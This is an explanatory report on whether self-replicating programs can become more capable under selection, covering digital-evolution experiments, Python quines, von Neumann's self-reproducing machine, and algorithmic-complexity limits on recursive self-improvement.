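# Can self-replicating programs increase their own capability under selection and resource limits?

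## What is a self-replicating program, and when has it become more capable?

A self-replicating program is a computer program that produces a copy of its own code when it runs. Computer viruses and worms are familiar examples. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes outside biology, write self-replicating programs to watch them evolve. The copies contain occasional errors, the resulting versions compete for limited memory and processor time, and the versions that leave the most surviving copies take over. Experiments have shown many times that programs evolve under these conditions. It is less clear whether a population becomes able to do more and more things or only becomes better at copying.

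### A memory with room for a hundred programs

A program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out one at a time. Imagine a computer memory with room for 1,000 instructions. It holds a single program, ten instructions long, that does nothing but copy itself into free memory, over and over. In each round, the processor carries out one instruction for every program present. If copying one instruction takes five rounds, a full copy takes 50. Each new copy starts copying itself too, so the population doubles every 50 rounds, and the memory is full, with 100 programs, by round 350. From then on, the computer deletes a program at random whenever a new one needs the space.

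Nothing evolves yet, because all hundred programs are the same. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists three requirements for evolution: replication, heritable variation and differential fitness. So far the programs only replicate. Variation comes from mutation, an occasional copying error that changes or omits an instruction. Many of these errors break the program, but if the altered program can still copy itself, its copies inherit the change.

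Now suppose an error removes an instruction the program doesn't need. The nine-instruction version needs 45 rounds per copy instead of 50. Random deletion affects both versions equally, so the ratio of short programs to long ones doubles every 450 rounds. The first short program may be deleted by chance before it copies itself. If it survives, its descendants need roughly 3,000 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half, and the long version keeps declining after that. This is selection, even though nobody picked the shorter program and no rule in the computer favours short programs as such.

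A self-replicating program that mutates and competes inside a simulated computer is a digital organism, and its heritable sequence of instructions is its genome. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray explains that he ran the programs of his Tierra system on a virtual machine partly for safety, so that they would be only data on the real one. Ray also distinguishes digital organisms from most other simulated evolution, in which the surrounding software scores the candidates and copies the best. A digital organism carries the copying code in its own genome, so a mutation can break or improve the copying.

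The programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray compares processor time to energy in biology, and memory to material and space. The comparison is limited because the experimenter decides how processor time is shared within a simulation, but cannot change the physics that governs the electricity and matter of the computer running it. For example, the experimenter can give more processor time to long or skilful programs.

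### Fitness, complexity and capability

Fitness is the rate at which a replicator (anything that passes its differences on to copies of itself) leaves surviving copies in a given environment. Complexity, in the loose sense, is how long or how intricate a program is. Capability is which tasks a program can perform, and at what cost in time and memory. It is easy to take a rise in one of these as evidence for the others. Here are five versions of the imagined program:

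| Version | Length in instructions | Rounds per copy | Tasks besides copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50 | none |
| One instruction trimmed | 9 | 45 | none |
| Two idle instructions added | 12 | 60 | none |
| Adding routine | 14 | 70 | adds two numbers |
| Adding routine, double processor time | 14 | 35 | adds two numbers |

The program with two idle instructions is longer than the original and less fit. The program with the adding routine is more capable but even less fit. Its numbers relative to the original would halve every 175 rounds even if adding took no time. In the last row the code is the same, but the computer gives double processor time to any program that adds correctly, and the programs that add take over. Whether selection keeps a new ability therefore depends on whether the environment rewards it.

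Copying is a task, so the trimmed program has become ten percent better at one task. This is a gain in capability only in the narrowest sense, since the argument is about whether programs get better at tasks other than copying.

These measures also diverge in real experiments. In one of Ray's runs, fitness rose as the programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 and the time for one copy fell from 839 processor steps to 146, but the programs gained no new task. Extra length can also be a handicap. When Ray set a 79-instruction program against a 93-instruction one, the longer program died out after about 6 million executed instructions. Another descendant in Tierra had only 36 instructions but a more intricate copying loop than its 80-instruction ancestor. Complexity may also grow without much help from selection. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small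 and Large Populations*, point out that selection is weaker and chance matters more in smaller populations, which is why many theories of the evolution of complexity give population size a role.

Fitness can also rise while capability falls. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes experiments that began with generalists, programs that could perform a variety of logic operations. Their descendants evolved in an environment that rewarded only EQU, which tests whether two inputs match bit by bit. They specialized in EQU and lost most of the operations that were no longer rewarded. But in populations descended from two of the generalists, the operation OR always survived and often improved along with EQU, though the environment did not reward it. Selection for one ability can apparently preserve or improve another.

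In a newer experiment, copying instructions competed with other code for space in each program. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started from random 32-byte programs and gave those that solved a mathematical task more opportunities to copy themselves. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of solved tasks dropped as they spread. That number recovered once more compact replicators left room for other code.

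Fitness isn't quite the same as copying speed either. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* summarizes an effect called survival of the flattest, seen in experiments with Avida, the most widely used software for digital evolution. At high mutation rates, slower copiers whose code tolerates errors tend to beat faster copiers whose code does not, because a fast program leaves few surviving copies if most of its offspring are broken.

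### From Barricelli's numbers to Avida

Artificial evolution is as old as the digital computer, according to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015). The mathematician John von Neumann developed the early theory, including a design for a machine that builds a copy of itself. Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments in 1953, on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann also worked. Barricelli's organisms were simpler than programs. They were whole numbers in a row of squares, and each number copied itself into the next row at a distance equal to its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers collided in a square, a new number could appear there, which served as a mutation. Barricelli published the results in Italian in 1954, and the English translation, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*,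 appeared in 2026. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”* (2026), Taylor and Bianchi call the original, to the best of their knowledge, the first publication on experiments in computational evolution. They add that it stayed obscure partly because the journal closed in 1964 and copies are hard to find.

Self-replicating programs in the strict sense followed within a few years. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, describes how Fred Stahl, a mathematics student in Detroit, put a self-copying program into a simulated computer in February 1960, with mutation included. The program produced one offspring, which fatally damaged its parent and could not reproduce. In August 1961 V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories invented Darwin, a game in which players' programs copied themselves around a shared memory and tried to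 destroy one another. A. K. Dewdney's column in *Scientific American* presented an updated version, Core War, in May 1984. Neither game had a mechanism for evolution by mutation, as Taylor notes, but Ray's Tierra, completed in 1990, did. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how Avida, created by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993, gave programs extra processor time for performing computational tasks.

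### Can capability rise, can it keep rising, and how fast?

Whether self-replicating programs can increase their own capability is three questions. The first is whether capability can rise at all through mutation and selection, without a programmer's help. The Darwin game shows why help from programmers has to be ruled out. Its programs improved a great deal in a couple of weeks. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) records that an early program of only 15 memory cells won a few rounds although it could only search and kill, while a program that could also reproduce needed about 30 instructions. Then one of the players, R. Morris, wrote a 44-cell program that nobody could beat. Each copy attacked at a fixed distance from the start of an enemy program, kept that distance if the attack succeeded, and changed it if the attack failed. New copies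 inherited a distance that had worked, but everything else that made the program good came from Morris. The rules also helped the players by letting them study one another's programs after each round.

No programmer improved Barricelli's numbers. At first, the fittest numbers spread and the rest disappeared, but Barricelli wrote in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* that such numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Selection could act only on a number's value. Barricelli concluded that reproduction and mutation were not enough to produce complexity, and changed the rule so that a number could multiply only in the presence of different numbers. Under the new rule, a number moved without leaving a copy behind. If it landed below a square that had held a different number, a second copy appeared, and the other number determined how far from the starting point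 it was placed. Groups of numbers that reproduced as units soon formed, and Barricelli named them symbioorganisms. A group can vary far more than a single number. If each of 20 members can take two forms, the group can take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

Barricelli then tested whether such groups could acquire a skill. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. When two groups competed for the same location, they played a game called TacTix, and the winner reproduced. The numbers in each group encoded its strategy, and the strategies improved over the generations. This is a rise in capability in the full sense, because playing TacTix is a different skill from copying. But Barricelli had written the rule that winners reproduce, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the environment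 rewards only copying, or how much of the skill comes from the experimenter's choice of reward.

The second question is whether capability can keep rising. The technical term is open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptations without settling into a final state. Barricelli soon found that evolution could stall. In universes of 512 numbers, a single variety of symbioorganism took over within a few hundred generations. After that, no collisions led to new mutations, and nothing changed however long the computer ran. New mutation rules often led to a different winner, but evolution still stalled. In other runs, parasites destroyed their hosts and then died out themselves. Ashford and colleagues report that worlds with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer. This suggests that a varied environment helps sustain evolution, though the activity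 may still eventually stop.

The third question is how fast capability can rise. This depends on the improvement in each generation and on the generation time, which is how long one round of copying takes. Faster hardware shortens the generation time but doesn't increase the improvement in each generation. Ray estimated that a real computer built on Tierra's principles would run about a hundred times faster than the simulation, so a population would go through about a hundred times as many generations in a day.

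Rapid growth in numbers does not show that capability is growing rapidly. In the imagined memory, the population doubles six times and runs out of space before completing a seventh doubling. After that, any improvement has to come from better programs replacing worse ones, at a pace that depends on how often useful mutations occur and how large an advantage they give. More memory would allow more doublings, but each one needs as much new memory as the population already occupies, and someone has to supply the energy and matter for it.

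## How does a program copy itself?

How programs copy themselves affects which changes their offspring inherit, and therefore whether a lineage can improve. The simplest method is to read the code out of memory, one instruction at a time, and write it somewhere else. The ten-instruction program in the imagined memory works this way. So do many computer viruses, according to the online tutorial *Quines*. In BASIC, the one-line program `10 LIST` prints itself because LIST is a built-in command that displays the program currently in memory.

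All these programs get their own text from the computer. A quine, by contrast, outputs exactly its own source code without taking any input or looking the code up. It is named after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine, who constructed a paradoxical sentence on the same principle. Quines are useful here because they keep the instructions they carry out separate from the text they copy, so one can change either part and see what happens to the next generation.

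### Why quoting the program fails

Suppose a program consists of one command in Python, a widely used programming language:

```
print('hello')
```

It prints the word hello but not the command around it. To get the command into the output as well, one can put the whole of it in quotation marks and print that:

```
print("print('hello')")
```

The output is now the shorter program, which is still not the program that ran. Each added layer of quotation gives a longer program that prints the previous one. The output always lacks the outermost layer, so a quine built this way would have to be infinitely long.

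The tutorial uses an analogy from *Scientific American* to explain how a program can copy itself without an infinite regress. An architect wants a blueprint for duplicating a studio, but the blueprint is part of the studio, so it seems to need a drawing of itself, which needs another drawing inside it, and so on. The architect solves this by adding a photocopier to the plan. The builders follow the blueprint to build the new studio, then photocopy the blueprint and leave the copy inside. Because they use the blueprint both as instructions and as an object to copy, it doesn't need to contain a drawing of itself.

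### A quine in two lines

In Python, the blueprint is a piece of stored text. A first attempt stores the printing command under the name `s` and prints it:

```
s = 'print(s)'
print(s)
```

The output is `print(s)`, which is the second line of the program. The first line is missing. It consists of `s = ` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, and the text can't contain a full copy of itself. But it can contain a gap, which the program fills with the text when it runs. A set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, *Recursion Theorem*, gives the finished quine:

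```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Three codes in the stored text need explaining. `%r` marks the gap and tells Python to fill it with a value written as it would appear in a program, including the quotation marks. `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. In the second line, `s % s` means "take the text `s` and fill its gap with `s`". The program then runs as follows:

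1. The first line stores the text under the name `s`.
2. The second line starts working through the stored text and outputs `s = ` unchanged.
3. At `%r`, Python inserts the whole stored text in quotation marks, with its line break written as `\n` again. This completes the first line of the output: `s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'`.
4. At `\n`, the output moves to a new line.
5. The rest of the stored text produces `print(s % s)`, with `%%` turned into `%`.

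The two lines of output match the two lines of the program. Logicians distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. "Boston is populous" uses the word Boston to talk about a city, while "'Boston' has two syllables" mentions the word itself. The quine uses its stored text as a template and mentions it by filling the template's gap with the same text in quotation marks.

### Why every general-purpose language has quines

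Python's gap-filling codes make the quine short, but a quine can be written in any general-purpose language. This follows from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) recounts that Kleene gave the theorem no special prominence and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note.

Write run(*e*, *x*) for the result of running program *e* on input *x*. The recursion theorem concerns any computable rule *f* that takes a program and an input. It guarantees that there is a program *z* such that, for every input *x*,

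run(*z*, *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

In other words, *z* behaves as if it had been given its own code along with the input. The proof requires the language to have a program for every computable rule, and a computable procedure *S* that builds a value into a program. If *e* takes two inputs, *S*(*e*, *y*) is the program that already contains *y* as the first input and takes only the second, so run(*S*(*e*, *y*), *x*) = run(*e*, *y*, *x*).

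Now take the rule "given *t* and *x*, build *S*(*t*, *t*) and work out *f*(*S*(*t*, *t*), *x*)". The rule is computable, so some program *e* carries it out. Build *e* into itself, and let *z* be the result, *S*(*e*, *e*). Then

run(*z*, *x*) = run(*e*, *e*, *x*) = *f*(*S*(*e*, *e*), *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

The expression `s % s` in the Python quine inserts a text into itself, just as *S*(*e*, *e*) builds a program into itself. The rule *f*(*z*, *x*) = *z*, which ignores the input and returns the program, gives a quine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer whose head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols. Moschovakis uses the theorem to prove that, for any alphabet of at least three symbols, some Turing machine that starts on a blank tape outputs its own description. A general-purpose language can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so it has quines too, provided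 its programs can output the characters they consist of.

The theorem covers more than copying, because *f* can be any computable rule. For example, a program can print its own length, or print itself with a particular alteration. So needing access to its own code doesn't stop a program from producing a changed version of itself. But the theorem doesn't supply the rule for making the change or give any reason to expect the changed version to be better.

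### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A quine outputs its own source code, but somebody has to save and run that code to produce a second generation. John von Neumann wanted a machine that would also build the next machine. He outlined one in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks compiled after von Neumann's death from lectures and an unfinished manuscript, gives a fuller account.

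Von Neumann imagined a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as rigid bars, switches and muscles. The machine floats among them and has four components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.
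- The tape carries a description of A, B and C, but not of the tape itself.

First, C has B make two copies of the description. C then has A build a new A, B and C from one of the copies. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. Burks points out that this leaves the parent without a description, so the parent can't reproduce again. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe a version in which B makes three copies, so parent and offspring each end up with one.

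The tape solves the architect's problem. In a later design, von Neumann replaced the floating parts with a grid of square cells, which makes the problem measurable. To describe a rectangle of *n* cells, a tape needs at least 2*n* + 12 cells, because it lists the state of every cell and separates the entries with commas. So a full description can never fit inside the rectangle it describes. Von Neumann's tape doesn't have to fit, because it describes only the machinery, and B can copy a tape of any length despite its own fixed size.

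B copies a tape rather than the machinery itself because B would have to stimulate a part to find out its state, and the stimulus could set the machine working and change it halfway through the copying. The tape doesn't change while B reads it. Programs in a computer's memory don't change when they are read either, since reading an instruction doesn't carry it out, so the ten-instruction program needs no separate description.

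A machine that could build only itself would not need a constructor for every possible machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, says that von Neumann wanted machines that could also do other useful tasks, and whose tasks could grow more complex as the machines evolved. He believed that machines below some minimum complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He used "complexity" to mean the difficulty of the tasks a machine can do, which is close to this report's definition of capability. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

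His design shows that a machine can build its equal. It can also build something more complex than A, B and C, but only if it is given a correspondingly complex description, and the design does not explain where that description would come from.

### Does the power to compute bring the power to copy?

A system that can carry out every computation does not necessarily support self-replicators, even though every general-purpose language has quines. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by studying cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change state at the same time. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Von Neumann's grid was the first famous example.

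An automaton is locally universal if some bounded region of it, which can grow when it needs more memory, can compute anything a Turing machine can. As the proof's minimum standard for self-replication, Cotler and colleagues require a bounded pattern that changes over time and eventually appears in any desired number of copies. They exclude patterns that never change because otherwise a patch of unchanging cells that merely spreads would count as a self-replicator.

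They then built a locally universal automaton in which no pattern meets this standard. It is a single row of cells that serves as the tape for Turing machine heads. One head on a clean tape can carry out any computation. Whenever a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow in the direction it went, so when it comes back, the arrow points towards it. If the arrow points away from an arriving head, either another head made it or it was there from the start, and the rules stop the arriving head for good. The rules also stop heads that end up side by side. As a result, each head stays forever between the starting positions of its two neighbours, and new heads never appear. A starting pattern can therefore affect only a limited stretch of the row, which has room for only a limited number of copies.

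This is consistent with the recursion theorem, because a head in this automaton can print its own description on the tape. But no new head ever appears to run that description. Quines copy only information, while this kind of self-replication also requires a copy of the head that does the copying.

Self-replication doesn't require universal computation. Christopher Langton's loops, which have 86 cells, copy themselves across a grid but can't carry out arbitrary computations. John Byl later cut the design to 12 cells and the time per copy from 151 steps to 25. Von Neumann's replicator would have needed an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Copying alone evidently takes far less complexity than von Neumann guessed, though these small loops can't build arbitrary other machines as his could.

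A stronger kind of universality does imply self-replication. A globally universal automaton can imitate every other automaton of the same or lower dimension, block by block, including those that contain self-replicators. This assumes that an imitated self-replicator counts as a real one, which seems reasonable, but nobody has yet found a complete definition of non-trivial self-replication. The negative result is safer because it holds under any definition that includes the minimum standard. Particular cases can still be hard to decide. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells with a very simple rule, is locally universal. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it supports self-replicators that are also universal computers, but this is unproved.

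For programs on an ordinary computer, the difference between printing a description and making a working copy hardly matters. As the paper notes about Tierra and similar systems, the computer does most of the construction. It allocates memory, interprets the instructions and gives each new program time on the processor, so a program only has to copy its code.

### Which changes do the offspring inherit?

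Von Neumann also considered what happens when one element of his machine changes at random. For this he added a fourth component, D, which can be anything and plays no part in reproduction. The tape now describes A, B, C and D.

If the change is in A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce. If it is in the part of the tape that describes them, the machine still works, but its offspring is usually sterile. If it is in the description of D, the offspring has a modified D and passes the modification on. A change in D itself would affect only that machine, because the constructor builds the next D from the unchanged tape. Von Neumann suggested that the definition of self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations, because otherwise growing crystals would qualify.

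The same pattern appears in a quine with a passenger, a piece of text that the program copies but doesn't otherwise use. In this three-line version, the passenger is the word `blue`:

```
p = 'blue'
s = 'p = %r\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (p, s))'
print(s % (p, s))
```

The stored text in the second line has two gaps, one for the passenger and one for the text itself. The third line does the copying. Suppose someone saves the output each time and runs it as the next generation. Here are six possible mutations:

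| Mutation | Altered program | First offspring | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger: `blue` becomes `glue` | copies itself exactly | carries `glue` | carry `glue` |
| Third line: `x = 2 + 2; ` inserted before `print` | adds, then prints the original program | does not add | do not add |
| Stored text: `x = 2 + 2; ` inserted before `print` | does not add | adds | add |
| Third line: `print` misspelled | stops with an error | none | none |
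| Stored text: `print` misspelled | prints a faulty program | stops with an error | none |
| Third line: `(p, s)` becomes `(s, s)` | prints the stored text in place of `blue` | has lost `blue` | have lost `blue` |

The addition stands for any new ability. It works immediately if a mutation puts it in the third line, but it disappears after one generation. A mutation that puts it in the stored text has no effect on the program where it occurs, but lets every descendant add. The first of these descendants is again an exact quine, with one more ability than its ancestor.

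The last mutation shows that a change in the copying machinery can have a permanent effect even though the change itself dies out, if it damages the text that the machinery copies. The altered third line is gone in the next generation, because the stored text still contains the correct version. But the altered line has already replaced the passenger with the wrong text, and all later generations copy that mistake.

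When a program copies itself straight from memory, its instructions are also its description. Its offspring therefore inherit any change that leaves the copying intact, including improvements to the copying code itself, such as the shorter copying loops that evolved in Tierra. In a quine, which stores its description separately as text, a better copying line lasts only if the same improvement gets into the stored text.

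### An exact quine never improves

Running an exact quine outputs the same program, so every generation is identical to the first. In mathematical terms, the quine is a fixed point of the procedure of running a program and keeping its output, which means that the procedure leaves it unchanged. Because the copies don't differ, selection can't favor one over another. A lineage can change only if the copying is inexact or if something comes in from outside.

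Inexact copying need not be accidental. The tutorial *Quines* includes a program, written in the language Haskell, that raises a serial number each time it prints itself. In Python, one can get the same effect by turning the passenger into a counter:

```
n = 0
s = 'n = %r\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

The output is the same program with `n = 1`, whose output has `n = 2`, and so on without end. Each generation is different, but the first program determines all of them. This example does not show whether such a program can ever produce more information than it started with.

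When programs take outside input, the first program no longer determines its descendants. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite a machine's description in response to stimuli, so that its offspring would inherit the effects of its experience. He called this a step in the right direction that needed much more analysis. He also noticed that his machines would get in one another's way as they multiplied, and that such conflicts might lead to natural selection. He expected the conditions for this to be complicated. As far as Burks could tell, von Neumann did little or no work on the manuscript after 1953.

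## Can a program produce something with more information than it holds?

A quine with a built-in counter outputs a slightly different program in every generation, yet anyone who has the first program can work out all the others. This predictability is the basis of an argument that closed systems can't improve themselves. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the futurist mailing list SL4, asked for a working example of recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. He ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve. He also ruled out random change followed by selection if the agents don't choose the fitness function themselves. One of his reasons for doubt was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". (He also objected that an agent able to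 test a smarter agent reliably would already be that smart, which is a separate argument.)

A limit on complexity implies a limit on self-improvement only if a more capable program needs more algorithmic complexity. Mahoney's claim about complexity is nearly correct, but this assumption about capability is wrong.

### The shortest description

Algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic information, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. For a string *x* and a fixed general-purpose computer *U*,

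K(*x*) = the smallest |*p*| for which *U*(*p*) = *x*,

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. A string of a million zeros holds very little information, because the Python program `print('0'*1000000)` produces it. That program has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. A record of a million coin tosses almost always holds about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the odds: the chance that a random string has a description at least *c* bits shorter than itself is below 2<sup>−*c*</sup>. For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

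A different programming language gives a different value of K, but the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A more serious difficulty is that no general procedure can find the shortest program. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string is simple, but proving that a particular string is not simple is much harder. In any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

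### How much a closed lineage can gain

Suppose that every program in a lineage outputs the next one, without randomness or outside input. To reconstruct the *n*th descendant, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, one needs only the ancestor *x*<sub>0</sub>, the number *n*, and a short routine that runs a program, takes the output as the next program, and repeats this *n* times. Therefore

K(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ K(*x*<sub>0</sub>) + K(*n*) + *c*,

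where *c* depends on the routine but not on *n* or the ancestor. Written in binary, *n* takes up about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits. A million generations can therefore add about 20 bits, plus roughly ten to mark where the number ends, plus the fixed length of the routine. A billion generations can add about 30 bits plus the same kind of overhead.

The counting quine comes close to this limit. After a million generations, its first line has changed from `n = 0` to `n = 1000000`. The six extra digits hold about 3.3 bits each, or about 20 bits in total. The true gain is smaller, because a million can be written more briefly as `10**6`. A lineage can also lose information if its programs delete parts of their code.

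The same reasoning applies outside computers. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The First Law of Complexodynamics* points out that one can specify the current state of any deterministic system, such as a set of colliding billiard balls, by giving its initial state and the number of steps since then. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* reports that Mahoney later proved a logarithmic bound for self-improving programs, and concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

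Mahoney's original wording ruled out even a logarithmic gain, and Peter de Blanc, another member of the list, refuted it with a machine much like the counting quine. The machine builds copies of itself, each with a higher model number than the last. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines can have a complexity no greater than that of the original. So some machine in the series must be more complex than the original, and the earliest such machine has a less complex parent. McCabe (2008) agreed in a reply on the same list and gave the correct version, which is that the complexity of an output can exceed the sum of the complexities of the function and the input by at most a small constant.

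Describing one member of a population requires one more term, for the bits that identify that member. In a memory that holds 100 programs, this is about seven bits. In a very large population, it can be so many bits that a single member is more complex than the whole population. For example, a short program can print every 1,000-bit string in order, although most of those strings have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits.

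The bound also covers many simulations of evolution in which mutations look random. Simulations usually draw their mutations from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence without obvious patterns. Anyone with the simulator, the initial population and the seed can repeat the run exactly, so the final population holds hardly more algorithmic information than those three do. Programs in such simulations have still acquired abilities that the first ones lacked, so the bound does not rule out growing capability.

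### Why more information doesn't mean more ability

A program can answer multiplication questions from a table of all products of two numbers from 0 to 99. The table has 10,000 entries but holds little algorithmic information, because a few lines of code can generate it. If 100 randomly chosen entries are replaced with random four-digit numbers, an exact description of the table must also list which entries are wrong and what they contain, which takes about 2,000 more bits. The program then holds far more information but is worse at multiplying. A descendant that corrected the errors would be more capable and less complex than its parent.

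*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same objection to the impossibility argument. Random noise has the highest possible complexity for its length, so a program could raise its complexity by taking in random bits without getting better at anything. Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilization spanning galaxies. By the mathematical definition, the universe and everything its inhabitants learned together hold only 400 bits, but the civilization could still solve problems far beyond any human.

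The example assumes unlimited memory and time, so it doesn't show that a real computer could do this. But the impossibility argument is also about what is possible in principle, so one counterexample that works in principle is enough to refute it.

A more careful argument for linking complexity with ability relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs. If a program solves it for every program up to a certain size, that size can't be much larger than the solver's own complexity. This seems to imply that a solver can only get better by becoming more complex. Yudkowsky replies that the argument treats an upper limit as if solvers actually reached it. A solver with 500 units of complexity can't handle every program up to a size much larger than 500, but Yudkowsky would be astonished if it could handle every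 program up to size 50. Most solvers are so far below their limit that they could improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

He does think that a self-improving mind without any input could not exceed the mathematical ability of his imagined civilization. That limit would restrict what a closed lineage can ever do, but it has no bearing on whether a small program can learn to add, sort or play chess.

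McCabe points out that a billion personal computers have only a little more algorithmic complexity than one, because describing them all takes only a description of one and an instruction to repeat it a billion times. Yet they can do vastly more computing in a given time. Similarly, a million exact copies of a self-replicating program add only about 20 bits plus overhead, but with a million processors they could search for an answer almost a million times as fast if they can divide the work. That would make the population more capable, though each program would be exactly as capable as before.

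### Faster descendants and logical depth

Capability includes how long a task takes, but K does not measure time. Suppose a program computes the answer to a hard question, then outputs a descendant with the answer stored in its code. The descendant has almost no additional algorithmic information, because its parent's code already determined the answer. But the descendant can reply at once, while the parent needed a long computation.

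AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows how large this difference can be. It started with the rules of chess and a learning procedure, played against itself, and reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules and procedure are simple to describe, while the trained program stores megabytes of numbers. If the random seed is fixed, describing the version after a billion games takes only about 30 bits more than describing the version after one game, because only the number of games has changed. Given unlimited time, the two versions are interchangeable, since the beginner could play the billion games before making its first move, but in an actual game it wouldn't have time to do this and would lose.

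A number can have a short description and still take a lot of work to compute. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) retells an example of this by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman. The number 2<sup>136</sup> + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it. A random number of similar size has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2<sup>136</sup> + 1 has a short description, which is that phrase itself, but computing the number from it takes much more work.

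The physicist Charles Bennett turned this difference into a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from a close-to-shortest description. Bennett's 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives the exact definition. A string has a depth of at least *d*, with a significance of *s* bits, if every program that outputs it in less than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than necessary.

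The running time of the single shortest program is an unstable measure, because a slightly longer program can be much faster. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that, for certain sequences of strings, allowing one extra bit reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* compares the depth of several strings and physical objects. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no description of it is much shorter than a verbatim copy, and a program can print that copy quickly. The second million digits of pi look random but have a short, slow program, so they may be deep, though nobody has proved it. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. A heap of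 broken glass is shallow because a single hammer blow explains all its matching edges.

Depth also distinguishes copying from development. When one bacterium in a flask of nutrient solution multiplies into many, the flask's depth hardly changes, because copying an original takes little computation. Bennett proved a slow growth law, under which a deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one only slowly. He argues that if a pseudorandom generator had supplied every accident in the Earth's history, living things would contain very little algorithmic information but would be about as deep as they are now. The logarithmic bound therefore allows a closed lineage to accumulate the results of a long computation.

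Those results need not be useful. A fossil, for example, is deep but does nothing. A lineage in which each program adds another digit of pi to its own code might keep getting deeper forever, but it would only get better at producing digits of pi. A simulated system can also lose depth after a very long run, once its own activity has destroyed the traces of its history.

How much usable structure a computation creates depends on its rules. Finzi and colleagues tested this on three cellular automata with equally short rules, each operating on a row of 64 black or white cells. They started each automaton from random rows, ran it for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30, since its output looks random to anyone with limited computing time.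 Only rule 54 gave the models much to learn, and they kept improving slowly because its patterns were complicated but partly predictable.

### Mutation supplies bits and selection filters them

True randomness adds information from outside the system, so the ancestor and the number of generations no longer determine the descendants. In a program of ten instructions on a processor with 32 different instructions, each instruction holds five bits. If a random mutation replaces one instruction, it takes about eight bits to record which of the ten positions changed and which of the 31 other instructions replaced the old one. A descendant can therefore soon become more complex than its ancestor, up to 50 bits if its length stays the same.

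Most of these bits are useless or harmful, and selection removes many of the harmful ones. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, by the physicists Christoph Adami and Nicolas Cerf, treats this as a series of random measurements of the environment, in which the population keeps the results that help and rejects the rest. They call the information that a genome holds about its environment "physical complexity", and argue that a genome's information content means nothing without reference to an environment.

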